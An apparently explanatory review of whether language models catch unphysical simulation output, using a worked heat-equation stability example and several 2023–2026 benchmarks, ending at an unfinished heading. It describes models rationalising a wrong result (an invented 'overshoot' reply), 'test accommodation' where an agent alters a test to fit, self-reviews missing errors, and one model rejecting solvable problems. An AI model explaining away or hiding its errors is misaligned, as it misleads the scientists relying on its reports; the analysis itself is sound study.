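# How reliably language models recognise unphysical results in scientific simulation

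## What an unphysical simulation result is and how one is recognised

A scientific simulation is a computer calculation of how a physical system behaves, based on the laws that govern it. For example, engineers simulate the airflow over a wing before building it, and astronomers simulate the inside of a star. A simulation can produce an unphysical result, which is an output that the laws or limits governing the simulated system rule out, such as a negative mass or a spot in a cooling metal rod that becomes hotter than any part of the rod had been before.

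People who run simulations professionally learn to check for unphysical results before they trust the rest of the output. They now give much of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write computer code. A model's ability to recognise unphysical results is different from its ability to recall physics, because it can state a law correctly and still fail to flag an output that breaks it.

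### From equations to output

A simulation starts from governing equations, which describe how the system behaves. Often they are partial differential equations (PDEs), which tie the rate at which something changes in time to the way it varies in space. For heat in a thin rod the equation is

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the temperature at position x and time t, and α is a property of the material that sets how fast heat spreads through it. In words, a point warms up when it is colder than the average of its immediate surroundings and cools down when it is hotter. The equation holds for every such rod, so the user must add the particulars. The initial conditions give the temperature along the rod at the start. The boundary conditions fix what happens at the ends: an ice bath might keep them at zero, or insulation might stop heat from leaving.

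A computer cannot calculate the temperature at infinitely many points, so the programmer divides the rod into cells of width Δx and time into steps of length Δt, and replaces the equation with an arithmetic rule that updates the cell temperatures from one step to the next. This process is called discretisation. The solver is the program that applies the rule, and its output is usually a table of values for each cell at each step.

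*Physics simulation capabilities of LLMs* (Ali-Dib and Menou, 2023) prints a complete diffusion simulation in fewer than twenty working lines of code, using the solver package Dedalus. Two lines state the equation and two more insulate the ends of the rod, which has length 1. The rest set the resolution to 256 and the starting profile to (x − 0.5)², and stop the solver after 1,000 steps of 0.001 each. Nearly every line is a decision about physics or accuracy, and the program would still run if many of those decisions were wrong.

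A language model can do four different jobs here. It can predict the system's behaviour without a solver, for example by reading a description of the rod and stating its later temperatures. It can also write the code, run the solver or interpret the output. *Solver to System* (2026) describes these last three as increasingly common uses of language models with PDE solvers. Some systems cover the whole process, and *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) presents one built around MOOSE, a widely used open-source simulation program. It has six agents, which are language models that act in steps through tools, such as running code and reading the output. One agent turns the user's request into a plan, another writes the input file, a third launches the solver, and others check that the run finished and analyse the data. The sixth tries to prove the result wrong. Manna and colleagues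 gave it a separate role because a run can execute without producing a result that should be believed, as an example with a five-cell rod shows.

### Heat in a rod, worked by hand

The simplest discretisation of the heat equation computes each cell's new temperature directly from the old ones:

new u_i = u_i + r(u_(i+1) − 2u_i + u_(i−1)), with r = αΔt/Δx²

The number r has no units and combines the material's properties, the time step and the cell width. Numerical analysts call this kind of rule explicit because it doesn't require solving a system of equations at each step.

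A long rod starts at temperature 0, measured relative to the surroundings, except for a single cell at 1. After one step, the hot cell's temperature is 1 + r(0 − 2 + 0), or 1 − 2r, and each neighbour's is r. Calculating two steps by hand for two values of r gives the following.

| | r = 0.25 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| After one step | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0, 1, −1, 1, 0 |
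| After two steps | 0.0625, 0.25, 0.375, 0.25, 0.0625 | 1, −2, 3, −2, 1 |

The left column looks like heat spreading out. In the right column, the hot cell falls below the temperature of everything around it, then rises one step later to three times the rod's previous maximum. The swings keep growing, with the centre cell at −7 after the third step and 8,953 after the tenth.

One obvious check is whether the rod still contains the same amount of heat, and it does. The values 1, −1 and 1 add up to 1, and so do 1, −2, 3, −2 and 1. This holds for any r, because any heat removed from one cell is added to a neighbouring one. Both columns therefore pass a conservation check, and the values at step ten would too.

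The right column breaks a different law, the maximum principle. Heat flows from hot to cold, so in a rod with no internal heat source, every cell's temperature must stay within the range of the initial and boundary values. Here that range is 0 to 1, and the first step already produces −1. A rod with a heater inside it can exceed its starting temperature, so applying the bound requires knowing whether the rod contains a heat source.

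Why does a larger r cause this? In one step the hot cell hands a share r of its heat to each neighbour, 2r in all. At r = 0.25 it gives away half of what it has. At r = 1 it gives away twice what it has and ends up in debt. The break-even point is r = 1/2. Course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, NTNU's *Stability*, make the argument general by rearranging the rule as

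new u_i = r u_(i−1) + (1 − 2r) u_i + r u_(i+1)

The three weights add up to 1. As long as none of them is negative, the new value is a weighted average of three old ones, so it cannot lie outside their range. The middle weight becomes negative when r exceeds 1/2. Süli (2024), in *Numerical Solution of Partial Differential Equations*, proves the corresponding theorem for a family of schemes. Below the limit, every value in the run stays between the minimum and maximum of the initial and boundary data.

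Values of r up to 1/2 are safe, but anything larger eventually fails. In a rod whose cells alternate between +1 and −1, each cell's neighbours are its exact opposite, so the rule multiplies every value by 1 − 4r at each step. The pattern flips sign but keeps its size at r = 1/2, and it grows when r is larger, tripling with every step at r = 1. Lecture notes from Drexel University derive the general factor for a wave of any length, 1 − 4r sin²(kΔx/2), where k measures how tightly the wave is packed. The cell-by-cell alternation is the worst case, and a single hot cell contains it from the start because it is a mixture of waves of every length.

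The failure can be less obvious than it is at r = 1. The University of Cambridge's *Stability of Finite Difference Methods*, a teaching demonstration of this scheme, suggests comparing r = 0.5 with r = 0.51. On a mesh of 100 cells, that means raising the time step from 0.00005 to 0.000051. At r = 0.51, the alternating pattern grows by only 4% a step. If the rod starts from a smooth profile, the pattern starts as rounding error, around one part in 10¹⁶, and takes about 900 steps to become visible. A run of 500 steps therefore looks fine, but the same program produces nonsense if it runs for 2,000.

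An unphysical result can also satisfy the maximum principle. With r = 0.5, one step from the single hot cell gives 0.5, 0, 0.5. The total is right and every value lies between 0 and 1, but the cell that held all the heat is now colder than both its neighbours, which would never happen in real diffusion. This jaggedness is ruled out at every step only when r is 0.25 or less, because 1 − 4r is then no longer negative. A scheme can also violate the maximum principle while remaining stable. The Crank–Nicolson method, a popular alternative that averages the old and new time levels, is stable for any r, but Süli points out that it satisfies the maximum principle only for r up to 1.

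No error message appears in any of these cases. The computer treats −1 as a valid number, and at r = 1 the run would continue for about 650 steps before the values became too large for ordinary double-precision arithmetic. A simulation that runs without an error message but gives a wrong result is called a silent failure. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example from molecular dynamics, which follows individual atoms in time steps of a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Suppose the user asked for a step of 2 femtoseconds. With a step of 1, the simulation takes longer but is otherwise sound. With a step of 10, it crashes at once, so the error is noticed. With a step of 3, it runs to the end but corrupts the thermodynamics. The paper claims that such errors leave no trace in the output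 and can only be found by reading the script. This is true of some silent failures but not all, since the rod at r = 1 also fails silently and its output visibly contains a −1.

### The ordinary checks

Most of what experienced people do to catch these failures is simple, and the rod can illustrate nearly all of it.

The first check is on units, because it takes almost no effort. Here r must be a pure number, and entering α in square millimetres per second while measuring cells in metres makes r a million times too large. A conservation check adds up a quantity that cannot appear or vanish, such as heat or mass, and compares the total with the starting amount plus whatever crossed the boundary. A bounds check finds values outside the possible range, such as cells that break the maximum principle, negative concentrations, or probabilities above 1.

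Limiting cases are situations where the answer is known in advance. For example, an insulated rod that starts at a uniform temperature must stay at that temperature. The short program that Ali-Dib and Menou print also has insulated ends, so its profile must flatten out at the average of the starting values, which one line of calculus shows is 1/12. It should reach that value by the end of the program's 1,000 steps. If it settled at any other value, the code would contain an error.

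Refinement means repeating the run with smaller cells and shorter time steps to see whether the answer converges. For the explicit scheme, Süli shows that the error is at most a constant times (Δx² + Δt), provided r stays within the limit. Halving the cell width and quartering the time step should therefore cut the error to about a quarter. The time step has to shrink along with the cells, because halving only the cell width in a stable run at r = 0.25 raises r to 1, and the solution on the finer grid blows up.

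Each field has its own versions of these. Manna and colleagues simulate crystal grains in copper, where large grains absorb small ones, so the number of grains should never increase. They also simulate an iron–chromium alloy separating into two phases. In that simulation, the total composition may drift by no more than one part in 100,000, and the free energy must fall overall because such a system always loses free energy as it evolves. The thresholds are partly a matter of judgement. No physical law requires the straight-line fit expected in grain growth to reach an R² of 0.90, the threshold Manna and colleagues set, and a correct run that is too short or has too few grains could miss it.

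### Right solution, right equations, right problem

Engineers have long divided the assessment of a simulation's credibility into verification, which checks that the equations are solved correctly, and validation, which checks that they describe the real system well enough. In *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2002) call verification primarily a mathematics issue and validation primarily a physics issue. Verification compares the simulation with a solution already known to be accurate, or with one built for the purpose (the method of manufactured solutions), while validation compares it with experiment.

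The rod at r = 1 fails verification even though its code contains no programming mistake. The NPARC Alliance, in a tutorial hosted by NASA, distinguishes verifying a code, which means finding and removing its mistakes, from verifying a calculation, which means estimating how accurate one particular run is. The program that turns 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 1, −1, 1, 0 applies the update rule exactly, and it gives good answers at r = 0.25. A reviewer who checks the rule for bugs but doesn't work out r from the settings will pass it. Oberkampf and Trucano list five ways to get a wrong solution even with a stable scheme: cells that are too coarse, time steps that are too coarse, an iterative calculation that stops too early, rounding, and programming errors.

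Validation compares the simulation with a real system, such as a rod lying on a bench. The real rod loses heat to the air along its whole length, but the equation above has no term for this loss, so the simulated rod will stay too warm. This is missing physics, an effect present in the real system and absent from the simulator. The simulation will still conserve heat, respect its bounds and converge under refinement, because every check in the previous section apart from units compares the simulation with its own equations. Only a temperature measurement, or someone who notices that the equation omits heat loss to the air, will reveal the problem.

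The two kinds of fault can hide each other. Oberkampf and Trucano warn that several errors may cancel and make a result look validated. For example, a coarse grid might flatten the rod's temperature peak by about as much as the missing heat loss would have. They also warn that in a complex problem people can mistake a coding error for a flaw in the physical model. This is why they treat verification as the first step of validation. Until a solution has passed verification, blaming its disagreement with the data on incomplete physics is a guess.

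Language models that write simulations from a plain request have made it urgent to ask a third question, whether the code states the problem the user meant. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts this question first, because the other two assume that the input file contains the intended equations. The paper calls agreement between the requested problem and the encoded one "intent fidelity". The two can easily differ in MOOSE, whose input file lists the terms of the equation and the boundary conditions one by one. If the file has no entry for a boundary, no heat crosses it. So if a user asks for a rod with its ends in ice and the model leaves out the entries for the two ends, MOOSE will accurately solve the problem of a rod with insulated ends.

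Sometimes the request is underspecified. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) stresses that descriptions in ordinary language leave choices open, and that different ways of filling them in can be physically valid but scientifically distinct. For example, "Simulate a cooling rod" does not specify the conditions at the rod's ends. If the simulation uses conditions the requester did not intend, the result may still be physical, so a reader needs to compare the output with the code and the original request to spot the mistake.

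### Making an error, missing it, and explaining it away

Suppose a language model has chosen the time step, simulated the rod at r = 1 and got 0, 1, −1, 1, 0. Here are three invented replies it might give.

"The centre cell has dropped to −1, below every starting value, so this output is wrong. I made the time step too large. I will rerun with r = 0.25."

"The run completed without errors. Heat has spread from the centre to the neighbouring cells, and total heat is conserved at 1."

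"The dip to −1 at the centre is expected. Heat leaves the hot cell so quickly that the temperature briefly overshoots, and the effect fades as the rod settles."

The same error lies behind all three replies. In the first, the model made the error and caught it, as people who write simulations routinely do. In the second, the model missed it. That reply includes a correct check, but the check could not have failed. In the third, the model noticed the −1 but explained it away as overshoot. A pendulum overshoots because it has inertia, but heat in this equation has none. The model also predicted that the effect would fade. One more step would have shown otherwise, because the next value at the centre is 3.

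The third reply is a rationalisation, meaning an explanation that defends a result but was neither derived from the evidence at hand nor tested against it. The term does not imply a motive or that the explanation is false. Strange results are sometimes right, and a good scientist defends them. If the rod had contained a cooling element, a reply that found it in the input file and worked out that it could pull the centre down to −1 would have been a proper explanation. A reply that made the same claim without opening the file would have been a rationalisation, even though it was true. In a closely related behaviour, which *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) calls "test accommodation", the agent alters the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the discrepancy.

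These distinctions matter because each failing needs a different kind of evidence. Counting faulty programs measures how often a model makes errors, but gives little evidence of whether it would notice one in its own output or somebody else's. Testing whether it notices requires a mix of results that the experimenter knows to be wrong and results that are sound, since a model that objected to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Explaining away is the hardest of the three to measure, because a fluent explanation reads much the same whether or not anything supports it. Somebody has to compare the explanation with the code and the numbers, as with the overshoot that was supposed to fade.

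## Tests of whether models can apply the physical laws they state

The easiest way to test whether a language model can apply a physical law is to set it a problem with a known answer and mark the reply. For several years, such tests supported the claim that models recite physical laws well but apply them badly. The strongest models of late 2026 have made that claim much harder to defend, and some of the evidence for it came from faulty marking. If the claim were still true, it would largely explain why a model accepts an unphysical result, since checking bounds or conservation means applying a law to a particular case.

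### Collisions between simple objects

In *InPhyRe Discovers*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on collisions between cubes, spheres and cylinders. They simulated each collision as a short video but showed the model only the first frame, with a description of the collision and a multiple-choice question about the outcome. In a typical question, the model must say whether the velocity of a red cube increases, decreases or stays the same when it hits a blue sphere, or whether there is no way to tell. The question can also give information that the answer depends on but a picture cannot show, such as the objects' masses.

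Three of the collision scenarios followed ordinary physics, while others deliberately broke physical laws. In the first, a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass. In the second, a large, light object hits a small, heavy one. In the third, an object hits a vertical wall and the question is about its vertical velocity, which stays the same because the wall only pushes sideways. Thirteen open models, with 1 billion to about 25 billion parameters, answered all three kinds of question, and accuracy exceeded 80% in only 6 of the 39 pairings of model and scenario. On the wall question, eight of the thirteen models scored below 10%. Blind guessing would have scored 25%, so they were probably making the same mistake repeatedly.

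Sreekumar and Boddeti also read the models' explanations and found that a model could state a law correctly, such as that an elastic collision conserves kinetic energy, and still get the outcome wrong, sometimes after inventing facts about the objects' material. This observation is central to the claim, but it comes from a qualitative reading of the outputs rather than a score.

It is less clear how deep the failure goes. Placing three solved examples before the question raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the wall question from 5% to 99%. When the examples also spelled out the relevant law, accuracy passed 90% in 32 of the 39 pairings. The examples may have given the answer away, since an ordinary wall never changes the vertical velocity, so these gains are weak evidence that the models could already apply the law. In the law-breaking scenes, replacing the videos in the examples with frames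 from unrelated videos changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in 87% of cases, so the models had mostly relied on the text of the examples and not on the collisions.

These are also small models by the standards of late 2026. Gemini 2 Flash, one of five lightweight commercial models in the same study, scored between 92% and 99% on the ordinary collisions. InPhyRe is good evidence of how small models from 2024 and 2025 handled pictures, but it is weak evidence about newer models.

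### Worlds where the textbook law is wrong

A model may score well on ordinary collisions because it has memorised the outcomes. Researchers can try to separate memory from reasoning by probing a model's internal states or, more simply, by changing the physics. In one of Sreekumar and Boddeti's altered scenarios, a moving object hits an equal one at rest and carries on at full speed. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was 74% on the ordinary version and 5% on this one, even though its prompt included two solved examples using the altered physics.

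Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tried the same idea on much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang invented two worlds and took a third from history. In the first, force produces speed rather than acceleration (F = mv instead of F = ma), so a block reaches full speed as soon as it is pushed and stops when the push ends. In the second, Decay World, every measurable quantity of a closed system shrinks by 1% a second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the size of an orbit. The third is Aristotle's world, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises on its own.

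No prompt named the world or its law. The model read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what an observer would see and had to work out rules from them, without using words such as "mass" or "energy" that would bring in standard physics. In a fresh session, it rewrote those rules in a form somebody else could apply. It then used them to predict new situations and reviewed its own work for errors. Two language models, one Claude and one GPT, judged each stage separately, and a human auditor settled their disagreements. Zhang had pre-registered the study, fixing the prompts, predictions and pass criteria before collecting any data, and had stored a digital fingerprint of the file that would expose later changes.

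Each model attempted each world five times. A trial passed only if everything before the review was right, including, in two of the worlds, the organisation of the rules. Six of 15 trials passed in the F = mv world, six in Aristotle's and none in Decay World. These counts overstate the models' difficulty with physics. In three of the nine failed trials in the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 gave correct rules and predictions but structured the list of rules badly, and none of the 45 numerical predictions in that world reverted to F = ma. In Aristotle's world, one of Claude's trials failed partly because Claude described some bodies in its rules as "denser", a concept that the instructions ruled out.

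In Decay World, models sometimes stated the law correctly but applied it wrongly. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong amount. According to Zhang, the most common cause was that the model treated energy as what decays and calculated everything else from it. For example, a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would fall by only about 0.5% a second, and a 10 cm swing would still measure about 6 cm after 100 seconds. In Decay World it measures 3.7 cm. In three trials, two by Claude and one by GPT-5.5, the model's rules passed both times, but at least one of its predictions failed, and the model then found no mistake in its review.

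Such reviews often missed errors. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained an error in the rules or predictions, and the model reported no error in 22 of them. This part of the study most resembles checking a simulation, but the samples are small and the judging was unreliable. In one round of disputed verdicts on Aristotle's world, the auditor agreed with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 cases, compared with 2 of 12 for the F = mv world. The audit covered only disputes, so it could not catch mistakes that both judges made.

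Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, worked on a larger scale and with newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, lets the model write Python and request measurements from a simulator, rather than only answer questions. The simulator follows a hidden law, which the researchers' software made by adding new structure to a published one. For example, a law for earthquake shaking might gain a term for the energy that rock absorbs along the way. The model has to find the altered equation from the measurements. A language model judge gave half marks for the published form and full marks only for the complete hidden law. It agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

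Across 118 problems, models fully recovered between 0% (GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model) and 42% (GPT-6) of the hidden laws. All 14 models recovered the textbook form of the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, but none found the altered law, which shows that they relied on memory.

The overall figures don't support the idea that knowing the familiar law makes the altered one harder to find. Huang and colleagues sorted the problems by how many models could write down the published formula before seeing any data. Models recovered the published form 92% of the time on formulas that every model knew, compared with 61% on formulas that none of them knew. In both groups, the models found the full altered law about 12% to 13% of the time.

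In another part of the benchmark, the models fitted formulas to real data, and how well a formula fit poorly predicted whether it made physical sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid in only 54% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. For neutron capture in gold, Qwen3.7-Max submitted the best-fitting formula, which included a second peak near 47 electronvolts that is absent from the data.

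### Questions with a flaw in them

Although the questions in these tests are meant to have answers, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, examined how models respond to questions that don't. They collected more than 15,000 faulty science questions from about 100 students, and tested four models on 1,000 of them that two annotators had independently judged to have no valid answer.

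One of their examples concerns a classifier, a program that sorts items into positive and negative. On balanced data its accuracy is 95%, its precision 90% and its recall 85%, and the task is to compute its F1 score. Precision is the share of the items it labels positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of the real positives that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.90 × 0.85 / (0.90 + 0.85) = 0.874

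GPT-4 gave this answer when the researchers asked only for an answer. When they asked whether the question had a problem, it correctly replied that the three figures cannot all hold on balanced data. For example, if a dataset has 180 positive and 180 negative items, a program with a recall of 85% finds 153 of the positives and misses 27. With a precision of 90%, those 153 are 90% of the items it labels positive, so it labels 170 items positive, 17 of them wrongly. It therefore makes 44 errors in 360 items, an accuracy of 87.8%.

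Recall alone shows that the figures conflict. An accuracy of 95% allows only 18 errors among 360 items, but the program missed 27 positives. The figures would agree if the 180 positives were among 880 items, because 44 errors in 880 is exactly 5%. So either one of the percentages is wrong or the data are not balanced, and the person asking should know this before using the 0.874.

The table gives the share of faulty questions on which each model pointed out the fault.

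| Model | Asked for an answer | Asked for an answer, with a hint that the question may have issues | Asked whether the question has a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The right-hand column overstates the models' ability. Every question in the test was faulty, so it is unclear how much of the 95% reflects recognition rather than a readiness to agree. The left-hand column is closer to ordinary use, and there GPT-4 scored only 18% on physics questions alone.

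Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of replies in which GPT-4 found the flaw in a question when asked about it but ignored it otherwise. In about 35% of the pairs, the reply that missed the flaw went straight to the arithmetic without considering whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered whichever part of the question made sense. The researchers then retrained Qwen2.5-72B on its own replies to both kinds of prompt, which raised its score without a hint from 11% to 68%. This suggests that much of the original failure came from habit rather than lack of knowledge. Some failures remained after retraining. A retrained model was given a question about a robot arm lifting gears with impossible negative weights of −2 kg and −5 kg, and it ignored the minus signs and worked out how many gears the arm could carry.

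### What physicists found when they re-marked the answers

All four of those models are old, and results differ for newer ones. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led team (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suspected that low scores on physics benchmarks were partly due to flaws in the benchmarks. Physics PhD students reviewed 250 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol that the graders of four benchmarks had rejected. In 143 cases, the question or the reference answer was wrong. In another 95, the model was right and the grader failed to recognise it. For example, one grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal to it. The model was wrong in only the remaining 12 cases.

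The team then removed or repaired the faulty questions in these four benchmarks and two others, and retested the models with a better grader. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy over repeated attempts.

| Benchmark | Material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | advanced textbook problems | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | undergraduate physics | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| PHYBench | up to Physics Olympiad level | 26.5% | 90.2% |
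| CritPt | research-level challenges | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| CMT-Benchmark | condensed matter theory | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| HLE-Physics | physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% |

Twelve in 250 can't be read as the model's error rate, because on two of the four benchmarks the model had up to five attempts at each question, and the reviewers saw only the questions on which every attempt failed. They never saw the questions it got wrong on only some attempts. The answers were also hard to judge. Two people reviewed 196 of them and disagreed about 56, which a third person settled. The two columns of scores also cover different sets of questions. None of these caveats comes close to explaining a score of 13%.

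The remaining errors matter more for simulation than the scores. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got right at most once in four attempts. In one, a projectile explodes in flight, and all four attempts applied a centre-of-mass argument to the places where the fragments landed, but that argument describes the fragments at a single instant, and they can land at different times. In another, all four attempts accepted that a system was superconducting and overlooked a case the question allowed, in which electrons cannot hop between sites. An ordinary limiting-case check would have caught that error. Both times, the model had the relevant physics but did not check whether its conclusion held in every case the question allowed.

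The re-marking also found a reply that counts against the flawed-premise result. One multiple-choice question asked for an electron's time of flight but gave no timing or distance data. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information did not determine an answer, and the grader rejected this because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds. Nothing in the question indicated that it might be faulty. This is only one case, though, and running Ahn and colleagues' test on current models, with sound questions mixed in, would provide much stronger evidence.

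### Fifty unpublished calculations

Even after an old benchmark is cleaned up, its problems may have been in a model's training data. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore asked specialists for research calculations whose answers they had not published. The resulting benchmark, *TheoPhysEval*, has 50 problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The models could search the web and run scripts, so this test too involves more than answering questions. One problem, on air or water flowing over a flat plate, requires solving the equations of fluid flow numerically.

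GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Each model had a single run, so small differences mean little. As in the Yale study, marking errors initially made the score too low. Chandra and colleagues first thought Astra had failed several more problems, but the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's.

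Some of the weaker models' mistakes came from using a correct result where it does not apply. For a problem set in four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case. Opus 5.5 similarly once took its starting data from a related paper, although the prompt specified different data. Astra's mistakes came instead from objecting too readily. Without web search, it got 46 problems right but rejected two solvable ones as impossible.

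### What is left of the claim

The claim that language models recall physical laws but cannot apply them no longer holds for the strongest models of late 2026 when a specialist has stated the calculation precisely. Recall alone cannot explain a score of 49 out of 50 on new research calculations. The claim still describes smaller and older models fairly well, and it may also hold, in a weaker form, for strong models when the correct law differs from the familiar one. The evidence for this weaker form is more limited than the headline numbers make it appear, because Decay World involved 15 trials with models older than Astra, and SciLaws-Bench requires models to find a hidden term in noisy measurements, which is harder than applying a known law.

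These tests do not show whether a model would notice that a result is wrong. In a well-posed question, somebody has already made sure that the information is sufficient and that an answer exists. Ansari and colleagues had good reason to discard or repair questions like the one about the electron, but the right reply to those questions was an objection. Removing such questions from a benchmark leaves fewer chances to test whether a model can spot a flaw.

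A question also identifies the quantity that matters, whereas the reader of the cooling rod's output had to think of comparing the coldest cell with the starting temperatures.

Marking usually covers only the final answer, so a model that reaches an absurd intermediate value, catches it and starts again scores the same as one that made no mistake. Long calculations with scripts probably involve many such corrections, so Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is indirect evidence that it checks its own work. But Astra had been told to find an answer, so failing to reach one was a warning that something was wrong. A finished simulation gives no such warning, so some experimenters plant defects in a solver and see whether the model notices.

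## Language models that predict a system's behaviour themselves

Researchers also test a language model's grasp of a physical system by asking it to predict, without a solver, what the system will do next. Such predictions help in spotting unphysical results because even a rough expectation gives a reader something to compare the output with. A reader who expects the hot spot in a cooling rod to fall from 1 to about 0.5 will question a value of −1, even without remembering the maximum principle. Language models have done badly in most published tests of this kind, although the tests mainly used models that are now old or small. Other researchers have looked inside networks for signs that they represent physics, but those results are harder to interpret.

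### Text games as small simulations

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, asked GPT-4 to do the job of the program that runs each of 31 text games. Each game illustrates a scientific or common-sense idea through a task such as adjusting the temperature of bath water or mixing paint. A game's state is a list of objects and their properties in JSON, a standard format for structured data. GPT-4 received the current state, the player's action and, in most versions of the test, a description of the rules, and had to write the next state. The researchers compared its answer with the real program's output.

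The study separated changes that an action makes directly from changes that follow without any further action. When a player turns on a tap, the action directly changes the tap. The cup underneath then fills with water, although nobody has acted on the cup. The second kind of change is closer to what a physics solver calculates, and it is the only kind in the cooling rod.

When something in the game changed, GPT-4 got the complete next state right at most 59.9% of the time. It predicted up to 77.1% of the direct effects of actions but at most 49.7% of the changes that followed on their own, a figure that fell to 24.4% without the rules. Its errors clustered in properties that need arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. When it had to predict both kinds of change at once, it often left values unchanged that should have changed.

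Errors also build up over a run. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulator that is right 59.9% of the time at each step has less than a 1% chance of being right after ten steps. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every step changes something and that no error corrects itself. Real simulations take far more than ten steps, and even 99.9% accuracy per step would give a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error.

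Four of the researchers also tried the task and scored 80% on five games that GPT-4 found especially hard. They had picked the examples so that GPT-4 would get about half of them right, so the comparison shows that people can do the task fairly well but is weak evidence of the typical gap between people and GPT-4.

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable test on newer models. Part of its benchmark consists of six small worlds with fixed rules, and a program computes exactly how each one evolves. The model must predict which properties will change and their new values. Predictions are scored by F1, the combination of precision and recall from the classifier example, and a prediction counts as correct only if the property and its value are both right.

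| Model | Predicting without feedback | Acting and seeing the results | Predicting the outcome of a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-3.8 Flash | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

These figures average two versions of the test. One spells out more of the rules, and the other leaves out details that the model must guess or infer, so models lose some marks because they lack information. The test also has few worlds, and the "Flash" models are not the strongest of late 2026. Still, DeepSeek's model had solved just over half of the TheoPhysEval problems with the help of scripts, so a model can evidently manage many hard calculations and still lose track of a small world governed by rules.

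Training a model specifically to predict a system's behaviour seems to help. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning made language models substantially more faithful simulators, although the gains depended on the environment's complexity and how much of its behaviour the training data covered. However, *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) notes that researchers still often score text simulators by how closely the predicted wording matches the true wording. This is a poor measure for physics, because temperatures of −1 and 1 differ by only one character.

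### A ball that should land at 50 metres

In *SimLM*, Memery, Lapata and Subr (2023) had a language model choose starting conditions that would produce a given result, rather than predict what happens next. The model had to choose a ball's initial height h and horizontal speed v so that its third bounce would land within 1 metre of a point 50 metres away.

On flat ground this is a school calculation. The ball takes a time t = √(2h/g) to reach the ground, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Under the collision rule in the paper, each bounce leaves the ball with 90% of its speed. The next two flights therefore last 2 × 0.9t and 2 × 0.81t, at horizontal speeds of 0.9v and 0.81v. Adding the three distances gives

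distance = vt(1 + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.9⁴) ≈ 3.93vt

A ball that leaves from 5 metres at 12.6 metres per second lands in the right place.

Google's PaLM-2 missed the target by 35 metres on average, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 missed by 19. With two worked examples in the prompt, the average misses fell to 22 and 16 metres. The models were better than these figures suggest, because Memery and colleagues treated the ball's bounciness as an unknown in order to test physical common sense rather than calculation. A model that assumed a perfectly bouncy ball and did everything else correctly would still have missed by 11 metres.

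In the SimLM method, a physics simulator runs the model's throw and reports the result, and the model criticises its own reasoning and tries again, up to five times. On flat ground one report should be enough to correct the throw, because the distance is proportional to the speed. If the ball lands at 40 metres and the target is at 50, the throw needs to be 25% faster. Yet with feedback and two examples, both models missed by about 15 metres on average. Without the examples, feedback made GPT-3.5 slightly worse.

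Wavy ground is much harder because the ball can bounce backwards. There, the worked examples alone raised PaLM-2's average error from 32 to 38 metres, while examples with feedback reduced it to 27. In a 3D pool game with five numbers to choose, no model potted the ball in more than 2% of trials, compared with 0.4% for random shots.

These results are for models from 2023. A current model that can solve research problems in theoretical physics would almost certainly find the right throw on flat ground, especially if it could write a short script.

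### Generated measurements that fit exactly

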